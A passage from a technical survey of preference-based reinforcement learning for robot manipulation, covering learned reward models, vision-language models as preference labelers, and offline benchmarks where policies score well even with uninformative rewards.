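Wang and colleagues also ran policies trained in simulation on a real Kinova arm. PrefO2O succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at picking up and placing an object, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. PrefO2O depends on source tasks that involve the relevant qualities. For example, if no source task penalizes spilling, the robot cannot learn from the comparisons to carry a cup level.

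### One reward model for many robots

A reward model for many robots and tasks needs far more data than people can compare. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which can be labeled automatically for training by giving frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video a progress score of $t/T$. This rule does not work for failed attempts, because the robot may grip a handle, lose it and end up where it started.

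Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use comparisons to learn from failures too. Nobody has to say how much progress a failed attempt made, only that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer creates training pairs in three ways:

- It pairs two attempts at the same instruction and prefers the one with the better outcome, such as a success over a failure.
- It pairs videos of different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction. The other video gets zero progress throughout, even if the robot did its own task perfectly.
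- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and prefers the original.

The model builds on the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL and learns to predict progress, success and which of two videos is preferred. To compare the videos, it takes both as input at once. A version that scored each video separately and used the Bradley–Terry loss was much worse at ranking attempts.

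The dataset contains about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Each pairing of a video with an instruction counts as one trajectory, so a long recording can appear several times. About 140,000 trajectories come from sources that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Creating the pairs required no new human preference labels, although some of the original datasets included human scores.

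The researchers tested what comparisons and failures add by training versions without them. They measured how closely predicted progress follows time in successful videos (1 is perfect) and how well final scores rank attempts of different quality. The ranking measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Follows time, simulated LIBERO | Ranking, simulated LIBERO | Ranking, new real recordings |
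|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The progress-only model's output tracks elapsed time almost perfectly, but the model often fails to separate good attempts from bad ones. Comparisons improve the ranking of attempts even when the training data contains no failures, and adding failed attempts improves it further.

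*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that scores each attempt directly, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The researchers also had too few failures, so they created them from successful videos. In one method, AI models write a different instruction for the same video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The other method cuts the video off early. Together with real attempts that people had scored, this produced 45,072 training examples.

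The 8-billion-parameter version was off by an average of 0.67 points on 2,831 test examples whose scores people had verified. This was the lowest error among 22 models, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from 2025 at 0.69. The 4-billion-parameter version was off by 0.85, or by 1.45 when trained without the artificial failures.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the larger version to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks absent from its training data. These are the success rates over 20 attempts:

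| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real Franka arm. In a bowl-moving task, a pretrained policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% after training with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

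This comparison somewhat favours Robometer's design, because the experiment needed rewards during each attempt and RoboReward was trained to score attempts at the end. Training data also affects the results. In ranking the new real recordings, the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and Robometer scored 0.64, but Robometer reached only 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. On RoboReward's own benchmark, that version of Robometer had an average error of 0.75, which was lower than the smaller RoboReward model's but higher than the larger one's.

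### Does the model recognise good work?

Both models work to some extent on unfamiliar robots and tasks, but unevenly. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot, about twice its overall error. *RoboValue* (2026) tests such models in simulation and on real robots. It reports that they mostly keep their strengths on new robots but can be poor at tracking progress that depends on earlier events.

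A reward model can also judge poorly on tasks that were in its training data. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested how well Robometer judged success on about 10,000 attempts from each of four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Robometer did poorly on the Goal group, although its training data included demonstrations of those tasks. Policies trained with its judgments also improved least on that group.

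*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 reward models detect a completed task or only the usual signs of one. The 1,117 test videos of real robots included cases in which the robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or finishes the task and then undoes it. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but scores during an attempt tracked how far it had advanced more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but worst at detecting when the robot had undone its progress.

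These errors matter more once a policy trains on the scores. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on a simulated drawer task with Robometer's reward. Over five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed became successes, but another 189 became wrong-object failures. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward. With the larger RoboReward model, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6, a problem that the success rate alone would have hidden.

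Neither Robometer nor RoboReward learns much about how well a robot completes a task. Robometer's comparisons distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, the right task from the wrong one, and forward motion from backward, but they don't compare successful attempts by gentleness or speed. Robometer also reduces every video to eight frames, so a slow success and a fast one can look the same. RoboReward's top score of 5 only requires the final state to meet the instruction, so a robot can earn it even if it scrapes the front of a drawer along the way.

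## Vision-language models as labelers

Robometer and RoboReward were trained on large collections of robot videos to judge robot behavior. A general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can roughly tell whether a drawer is open without any robot training, so it can answer preference queries in place of a person or a scripted teacher.

### Two images and a sentence

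Most work on this idea starts from a system that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built on top of PEBBLE. It keeps PEBBLE's relabeling and policy training but compares single images instead of clips:

1. A program draws two random images from the robot's stored experience.
2. The VLM receives both images and a goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes each image and any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
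3. A second prompt contains this description and asks for a label: the first image, the second, or no preference.
4. The program discards "no preference" answers and trains an image-based reward model on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Only the goal changes from task to task. Asking the model for a description before the label seems to help, since a version without this step did worse on three of four tasks.

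Using single images avoids the credit assignment problem, because each label compares just two states. But each label covers less of the robot's behaviour, and the budget was 20,000 queries per Meta-World task.

The 2024 experiments covered seven simulated tasks. Google's Gemini Pro labeled six of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4V labeled cloth folding, where Gemini did poorly. On every task except cloth folding, policies trained on the VLM's labels matched or beat those trained on labels from a scripted teacher. The VLM's labels worked better than the scripted ones on Sweep Into, where the robot must push a cube into a hole. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the built-in reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

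To make the Meta-World images easy to judge, the researchers started the gripper near the object, pointed the camera at the object, and made the robot transparent in the simulator. The policy took exact positions as input, not images.

### Why comparisons beat scores

When the same VLM instead scored single images from 0 to 1, the resulting policies were worse on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores predicted 0 everywhere, probably because the VLM had given most images a 0. The VLM may score both a closed drawer and one open by a centimetre as 0, but it can still rank them when it compares them directly. Comparisons also don't require the VLM to use the same scale across thousands of answers.

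An older approach uses an embedding model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors, and rewards the robot when the image vector is similar to the vector for the goal. In these experiments, such rewards worked only for balancing a pole on a cart.

### Where the labels go wrong

Wang, Sun and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the simulator's reward. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images.

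Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, measured the same effect with five newer open models of 8 to 78 billion parameters. The models compared two frames from a single demonstration, with a prompt that encouraged them to abstain when unsure. Accuracy here counts only the pairs they answered:

| Frames between the two images | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
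| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Out of 100 pairs in the first row, roughly 15 would get a correct label, 9 a wrong one and 76 none. The last two rows average over fewer tasks, because not every task had results for large gaps. Frames from one demonstration are also a fairly easy test. They show whether a model can detect that a drawer has moved further, but not whether it would recognize that a robot is opening the wrong drawer.

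A single image can't show whether a drawer slid open gently or flew open. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing the VLM the robot's path on the final image. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the VLM key frames, such as those where the robot pauses or abruptly changes direction, and has a language model read the states and actions as text. If their labels differ, weighted rules favour the VLM when the clips look different and the language model when one motion is much more uneven than the other. Giving the frames and text together to a single model worked poorly.

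In eight simulated tasks, PRIMT's policies were competitive with policies trained on scripted labels. Better labels were only part of the reason, because PRIMT also uses a language model to generate example trajectories before training and slightly worse versions of preferred trajectories during training.

Some errors are systematic. Wu and colleagues found that, with RL-VLM-F's prompt, the VLM often favoured the second image, so its answer depended on the order of the images. It also attributed features of one image to the other. Having the VLM describe each image separately before comparing them greatly reduced both problems. PRIMT instead repeats each query with the clips in random order and takes the majority answer. If the VLM always picks the second clip, its answers conflict when the order changes, which lowers the confidence PRIMT assigns to the label.

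VLM labels can also be slow to obtain. The 78-billion-parameter model in the SPEAR experiments took about 30 seconds per query, while a person usually needs only a few seconds. At that rate, 20,000 sequential queries would take almost a week. Smaller models cost less but may label less well. In PRIMT, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini cut the cost by 94% but lowered performance by 16 to 26%.

### Letting a cheaper model answer first

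*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, a method that uses an embedding model to label most pairs of segments and saves a slower, more reliable source, called the oracle, for uncertain cases. To label a pair with the embedding model, ROVED adds up the similarity between each image in a 50-step segment and the written goal, then marks the segment with the higher total as preferred. An embedding model can label a pair in under 0.009 seconds, compared with about five seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

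These labels are too noisy to use unfiltered, so ROVED checks them against the reward model. If the reward model assigns a label probability $P$, the mismatch is $-\ln P$. ROVED keeps labels with a small mismatch and reverses those with a mismatch above 6.9, which corresponds to $P$ below about 0.001. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends some of them to the oracle.

Reversing labels is risky because the reward model may be wrong, a risk it shares with SURF's pseudo-labels. In *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier version of ROVED, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues found that filtering without outside labels amplified the errors. ROVED therefore starts with 250 oracle labels.

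The oracle's labels also improve the embedding model. ROVED leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additional layers on top of it. These layers learn from the oracle's labels and from a second task that needs no labels, predicting which action the robot took between two consecutive images. Without the second task, success rose at first and then fell, because the oracle's labels covered only the early, clumsy behaviour.

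On most of eight simulated Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It used 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. Starting from an embedding model already adapted to a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer, increased the reduction to between 75% and 90%. In the best case, 2,500 labels replaced 25,000, although the lower count apparently excludes labels for the earlier task.

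Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle can be a person or a VLM, but do not say what answered the queries in the main experiments. *Preference VLM* calls the same kind of labels "human feedback" without describing any annotators. Labeling five runs of PEBBLE, with 25,000 labels each, would take a person more than 100 hours, so the oracle was probably a scripted teacher. In a separate test on a few tasks, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F in that test, using 10,000 VLM queries to RL-VLM-F's 20,000.

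### Asking questions the VLM can answer

SPEAR wastes fewer queries by predicting which pairs the VLM will be able to judge. A small network learns from the VLM's past answers and abstentions, much as DAPPER learned from people's "can't decide" answers. SPEAR scores each pair by multiplying the predicted chance of an answer by the expected information gain. A pair with an expected gain of 0.35 bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.07, so it ranks below a pair with 0.15 bits and a 90% chance, which scores 0.135.

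Like PEBBLE, SPEAR needs something better than random motion to compare early in training. It has the VLM write a rough reward function as code, using only quantities a real robot could measure, such as the distance between gripper and handle. The robot trains with this reward until it stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from preferences. SPEAR also sometimes hands control to a random policy so the robot keeps finding new states.

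Wu and colleagues compared methods on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using the same 78-billion-parameter VLM for RL-VLM-F and SPEAR. The table shows average success over the last tenth of training:

| Method | Training signal | Drawer Open | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Scripted labels | 10.0% | 51.4% |
| Text2Reward | Reward code written by a VLM | 34.8% | 63.4% |
| RL-VLM-F | VLM labels for random pairs | 33.9% | 65.1% |
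| SPEAR | Reward code, then VLM labels for selected pairs | 86.4% | 88.9% |

PEBBLE scored low despite error-free labels, so this comparison measures more than label quality. SPEAR also had help with exploration, which PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F did not have.

A test on the drawer task without the rough reward shows more clearly what query selection contributes. RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries to reach 30% success, and the VLM abstained on 55.5% of them. SPEAR needed 960 queries, with 29.6% abstentions, so each method used about 700 labels. SPEAR cut total time from 13.6 to 9.1 hours, mainly by asking fewer questions the VLM couldn't answer.

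In other tests, the researchers replaced the VLM with a program that imitated its abstentions and errors. On the drawer task, choosing pairs at random led to 14% success, and choosing the most uncertain pairs led to 21%. Choosing pairs that were easy to tell apart raised success to 70%, and combining the two criteria raised it to 81%.

SPEAR also learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball on a real Mobile ALOHA robot, without first training in simulation. Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered 720 queries for the drawer, 660 for the window and 500 for the ball. Wu and colleagues report that the policies converged after 12,600 to 18,200 steps but do not give success rates. At about one second per step, each task took roughly four to six hours of robot time, and a person had to reset the object after every 50 steps. The drawer task needed about 364 resets, whereas a person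 could have answered all 720 of its queries in about an hour or less.

*CoRe* (Ni, 2026) also combines rewards with VLM feedback and reports better and faster learning than existing approaches on ten simulated and five real manipulation tasks.

### Ranking several images at once

A VLM can also rank several images in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, train the reward model on such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\sigma^{(1)}$ is the best of $K$ images and $\sigma^{(K)}$ the worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

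$$P\big(\sigma^{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \sigma^{(K)}\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}}$$

For three images with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the best one first is 0.67, and the probability of then picking the second-best is 0.73. The probability of the correct ranking is their product, 0.49. With two images, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

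The same ranking can also be split into pairs. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, which an ordinary reward model can learn from. Katkuri and colleagues compared both approaches with methods that ask about one pair at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the labels, and every method received four rankings or pairs per round of training. These are the average success rates over five runs in simulation:

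| Training data for the reward | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
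| Single pairs, one prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Single pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |

Plackett–Luce had no statistically significant advantage over splitting the same rankings into pairs once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Results varied widely between runs. On Door Close, for example, splitting rankings of five into pairs produced success rates from 0% to 100%. Ranking used about 728 VLM calls per run, compared with 1,456 for RL-VLM-F, but asking about single pairs with one prompt needed no more calls than ranking.

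Surprisingly, ten comparisons per query did not clearly beat one. This may be because the prompt required a complete ranking even when the images barely differed, whereas RL-VLM-F let the VLM decline to choose. The SPEAR measurements suggest that many of these forced answers would be little better than guesses.

Choosing more varied images seems to matter more than the format of the answer. In a small test on the drawer task with one ranking of three images per round, randomly chosen images led to 27% success over three runs, while images from different stages of the task led to 93%.

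### Whose preferences the robot learns

When a VLM answers the queries, a person can express preferences to the robot only through the written goal. The goal "to open the drawer" does not mention scraped paint or a slammed drawer, so any preference about those has to come from what the VLM learned in training. Even a VLM that learned such preferences would need to detect these problems, and most of these systems give it single images, which may not show them.

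Describing the goal in more detail gives the person more control but brings back some of the work of writing a reward. For the button task, Katkuri and colleagues told the VLM to rank images by the visible length of the button's shaft and to use the position of the robot's fingertips only to break ties, which is close to a hand-engineered reward in words. They also had to try several camera positions. In their setup, Qwen3-VL, which labeled SPEAR's real-robot tasks, produced no successful policies on a simple reaching task.

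Written instructions can describe how a robot should move as well as what it should achieve. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) tests whether VLMs can choose among candidate paths according to a user's instructions about style and distance from objects.

Most reported label accuracies measure agreement with something other than human judgment. RL-VLM-F and PRIMT's main experiments use the simulator's reward as the correct answer, and SPEAR's test uses progress through a demonstration. PRIMT also compares its labels with those of human experts, and accuracy was again higher when the clips looked more different. *R2S-Eval* (2026) checks a VLM's agreement with people who compare videos for overall quality, but uses the VLM to rank finished policies. Good agreement there would not guarantee good labels during training, because the robot's early attempts often look alike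 and VLMs are least reliable on similar clips.

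## Learning from fixed datasets, and benchmarks that barely need the labels

A vision-language model can reduce the human effort needed for labelling, but the robot still has to practise. When SPEAR taught a real robot to open a drawer, a person had to reset the drawer hundreds of times, even though the model supplied every label. Offline learning avoids this by training the policy entirely on existing recordings. It also makes success harder to interpret, because good recordings can produce a good policy even if the reward model has learned nothing.

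### From recordings to a policy

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, introduced a method called OPAL. Two years later, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, expanded it and renamed it OPRL. Most later offline work uses a similar procedure:

1. The starting point is a large dataset of states and actions without rewards. It may contain random motion, attempts by several policies, or recordings of other tasks.
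2. A program cuts the recordings into segments and pairs them.
3. A teacher compares a small number of pairs, and a reward model learns from the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. OPRL alternates between the two, using its latest reward models to choose the next query.
4. The reward model scores every step in the dataset.
5. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these scores.

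The clips already exist, so the robot does not have to perform a risky motion before someone can judge it. Some offline methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels.

### Why the policy stays close to the data

If every recording shows the arm pulling the drawer gently, the critic still produces an estimate for a violent jerk, but no data can correct it. Some estimates for unfamiliar actions will be too high by chance, and training shifts the policy towards those actions. A practising robot would try the jerk, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but an offline algorithm can't because it learns only from the recordings.

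Offline algorithms therefore avoid or penalize whatever the data does not cover, a principle called *pessimism*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) only imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[ \log \pi(a \mid s)\; e^{(R - V(s))/\beta} \right]$$

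Here $R$ is the return recorded after action $a$, $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $\beta$ controls how selective the imitation is. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, so every action has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. AWR then becomes plain behaviour cloning, and if the recordings show an expert, it imitates the expert without any reward.

### Replacing the reward with a constant

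Shin and colleagues tested how much the popular D4RL datasets need a reward at all. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. Neither constant says anything about which steps are better. They then compared the results with those of the true reward and of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \max(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random}),\, 0\big)}{\text{true} - \min(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random})} \times 100\%$$

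The degradation is 0% if the best of the three alternatives matches the true reward, and 100% if all three are equally far below it.

The locomotion datasets have names that describe where the recordings came from. *Random* data comes from an untrained policy, *medium* from a partly trained one and *expert* from a nearly optimal one. *Medium-expert* mixes the last two, and *medium-replay* contains the attempts a policy made while it was still learning. These are some of Shin and colleagues' results with AWR, averaged over three runs:

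| Simulated dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Traffic merging | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Franka Kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
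| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The researchers set a threshold of 20% and kept the first five domains for testing reward learning. In the mazes, the recordings show a ball moving to random places, so imitation alone does not get it to the target. The last two of the five barely qualify. HalfCheetah-random is right at the threshold, and the kitchen scores are so low that rounding hides the difference between them.

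The 2021 version of the test used the same scores but calculated degradation by dividing by the absolute value of the true-reward score, and it set the threshold at 25%. HalfCheetah-random had a degradation of 539% because its true-reward score of 11 is close to zero. The test selected the same five domains, this time with the kitchen right at the threshold.

A low degradation percentage does not always mean that the recordings are sufficient. On HalfCheetah-expert, AWR had 0% degradation but scored only 468 even with the true reward. BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the average reward, which is much better evidence that expert recordings are enough. The need for a reward also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, AWR's degradation was only 4.6%, but CQL's score fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with the average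 reward.

### How a constant can teach a robot to hop

The simulated one-legged hopper's task is to move forward quickly, and an attempt ends when it falls. Suppose every step earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. If the hopper falls after ten more steps, the return is about 9.6, but if it stays upright for a long time, the return approaches 100. AWR therefore gives more weight to the actions that kept the hopper upright. If most of the data comes from competent hopping, staying upright also means moving forward.

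This explains why the two constants give different results on Hopper-random. When every reward is zero, AWR copies the random behaviour in the data and scores 29. When every reward is the average, which is positive, AWR favours longer attempts, and that is enough to match its score with the true reward. A negative constant would make it favour early falls. Comparisons leave the reward's zero point undetermined, but where it falls can decide whether a task is solved.

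Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that some pessimistic algorithms succeed even with a misleading reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0$$

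Here $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong, and $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair absent from the data and 0 otherwise. The policy is trained to maximize $\tilde r$ while staying within the data, both now and at later steps. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal for the real task, the choice of $\tilde r$ hardly affects performance on that task. The proof assumes that the data covers everything the best policy would do.

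Behaviour cloning, by contrast, copies each action regardless of where it leads, including actions that came shortly before a fall. A pessimistic algorithm avoids states missing from the data, such as those after a recording stops at a fall, so it favours actions that let the hopping continue.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies in simulation, replacing the true reward with zeros, random numbers or the true reward multiplied by −1. These are the scores of ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

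| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random numbers | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

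On Hopper-medium, ATAC did better when its reward penalized hopping forward than when it rewarded it. The medium-replay and HalfCheetah datasets do need a proper reward. Medium-replay data shows many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. HalfCheetah attempts always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how good they are.

Two details complicate these results. The researchers chose the settings for each dataset and reward by the true score, so the wrong-reward policies got some indirect help from the true reward. They also trained those policies on data without the steps in which the hopper or walker falls. Removing these steps made little difference to ATAC, but it matters for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which many offline PbRL papers use. On Hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 61 with the true reward and 17 with all rewards set to zero. But it scored 6 with the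 true reward when the same steps were removed, so the drop from 61 to 17 does not show that IQL needed the reward.

Manipulation datasets can have the same problem. Li and colleagues built datasets for 15 Meta-World tasks from a scripted controller, mostly with noise added to its actions, and ended each attempt when it succeeded. For opening a drawer, IQL reached 93% success with the true reward, 84% with all rewards set to zero and 52% with the reversed reward, while behaviour cloning reached 88%. In the original version of Meta-World, every attempt lasts 500 steps, so its length doesn't reveal whether it succeeded, but expert recordings can still make the reward unnecessary.

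The survival instinct can be useful on a real robot, because recordings of competent behavior limit the damage a faulty reward model can do. But it also limits how much preferences can change the robot's behavior. If every recording shows the drawer opening fast, a pessimistic algorithm will not learn from new labels to open it slowly.

### High scores with few labels

A high score on one of these datasets does not show that the robot learned anyone's preferences. In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give every step in a preferred segment a reward of 1 and every step in a rejected segment −1, then run an ordinary offline algorithm. Their method scored 109.9 on Walker2d-medium-expert using labels generated from the simulator's reward, compared with 111.7 using the true reward itself. They suggest that preference data can contain enough information to compete with true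 rewards. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, behaviour cloning on the full dataset scored 103 without any labels or rewards.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many labels their method, *DPR*, needs. They trained a diffusion model to distinguish steps in preferred segments from steps in rejected ones, used it to compute rewards, and trained the policy with IQL. With two crowdworker labels, the average score over nine simulated locomotion datasets was 64.8, compared with 78.8 with 2,000. They conclude that two labeled pairs are enough for good performance.

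The results on individual datasets suggest another explanation. Going from two labels to 2,000 raised the score only from 72.5 to 74.5 on Hopper-medium and from 109.1 to 111.9 on Walker2d-medium-expert. But it raised the score from 33.9 to 87.5 on Hopper-medium-replay and from 60.6 to 88.0 on HalfCheetah-medium-expert. The extra labels made a large difference on the same two datasets where ATAC needed a proper reward. Where two labels were nearly sufficient, the recordings probably accounted for most of the score.

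ATAC with every reward set to zero averages 70 on these nine datasets. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, IQL with an ordinary reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels averages about 73. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the offline algorithms differ, and IQL with zero rewards averages only 49. Still, a score of 73 is weak evidence that the labels helped unless there is a baseline that uses the same algorithm with an uninformative reward.

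### Which datasets researchers still use

*DPR* uses D4RL locomotion and a set of simulated hand tasks. Its main experiments compare several kinds of reward model, and for the hopper they also include the true reward, but they do not test a constant or random reward. The main experiments in *Binary Reward Labeling* also leave out constant and random rewards.

The locomotion datasets remain common in 2026. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses six of them, along with two navigation datasets and five Meta-World tasks, to compare its reward model with other reward-learning methods. On two of the six, Hopper-medium-expert and Walker2d-medium-expert, ATAC scored 106 and 97 with all rewards set to zero, compared with 104 and 106 with the true reward. Luu and colleagues test VOTP on Hopper, Walker2d and Meta-World. With ten labels and no pseudo-labels, policies came much closer to the true-reward score on Hopper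 and Walker2d than on Meta-World, so the Meta-World results are probably the better test of what VOTP's pseudo-labels add.

Some researchers have changed their benchmarks. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids D4RL because policies can score highly there even with incorrect rewards. It uses Meta-World with one expert demonstration and 100 or 200 preference labels, and tests whether the preferences are still necessary once the robot has the demonstration. This test matters when expert data is available, because the method may work because of the demonstration rather than the preferences.

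Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. They estimate how much a dataset favours good behaviour by

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\big)}$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained with the three wrong rewards. If 100 is the best possible score, the ATAC results give a bias of about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah-medium-expert. For preference learning, a dataset with a low value is the better test. Calculating it requires only more training runs, with no new labels.

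### Active queries where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues used the five selected domains to compare ways of choosing queries. OPRL trained seven reward models and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most, or those with the highest expected information gain. The labels came from a scripted teacher. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of AWR with the true reward. The last column converts the better result from the two constant rewards to the same scale:

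| Domain | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain | Best constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 13 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | below 0 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | below 0 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 75 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 80 |

The evidence that the labels worked is clearest in the mazes, where 10 to 15 labels raised the score far above what any constant reward achieved. In the kitchen, labels on randomly chosen pairs did only slightly better than a constant reward.

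The evidence for choosing queries by disagreement is weaker. Shin and colleagues write that it beat random selection on all five domains, but it did worse on traffic merging. Its lead on the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to 1 with an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. The best rule also depends on the offline algorithm. When CQL trained the policy, disagreement scored 55 on the small maze, compared with 87 for random selection.

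*OPRIDE* (2026) shows that choosing offline queries to maximize information gain about the reward does not guarantee a good policy, much as Hu and colleagues found in experiments with robots that learn by trial and error. A query may reveal a lot about the reward in a part of the data where returns are low, which a good policy would avoid. Conversely, an action with a known reward of zero may lead to a state with a high return. OPRIDE instead chooses queries to improve the policy, and it uses a smaller discount factor for high-variance data points so that uncertain predictions about the future count for less.

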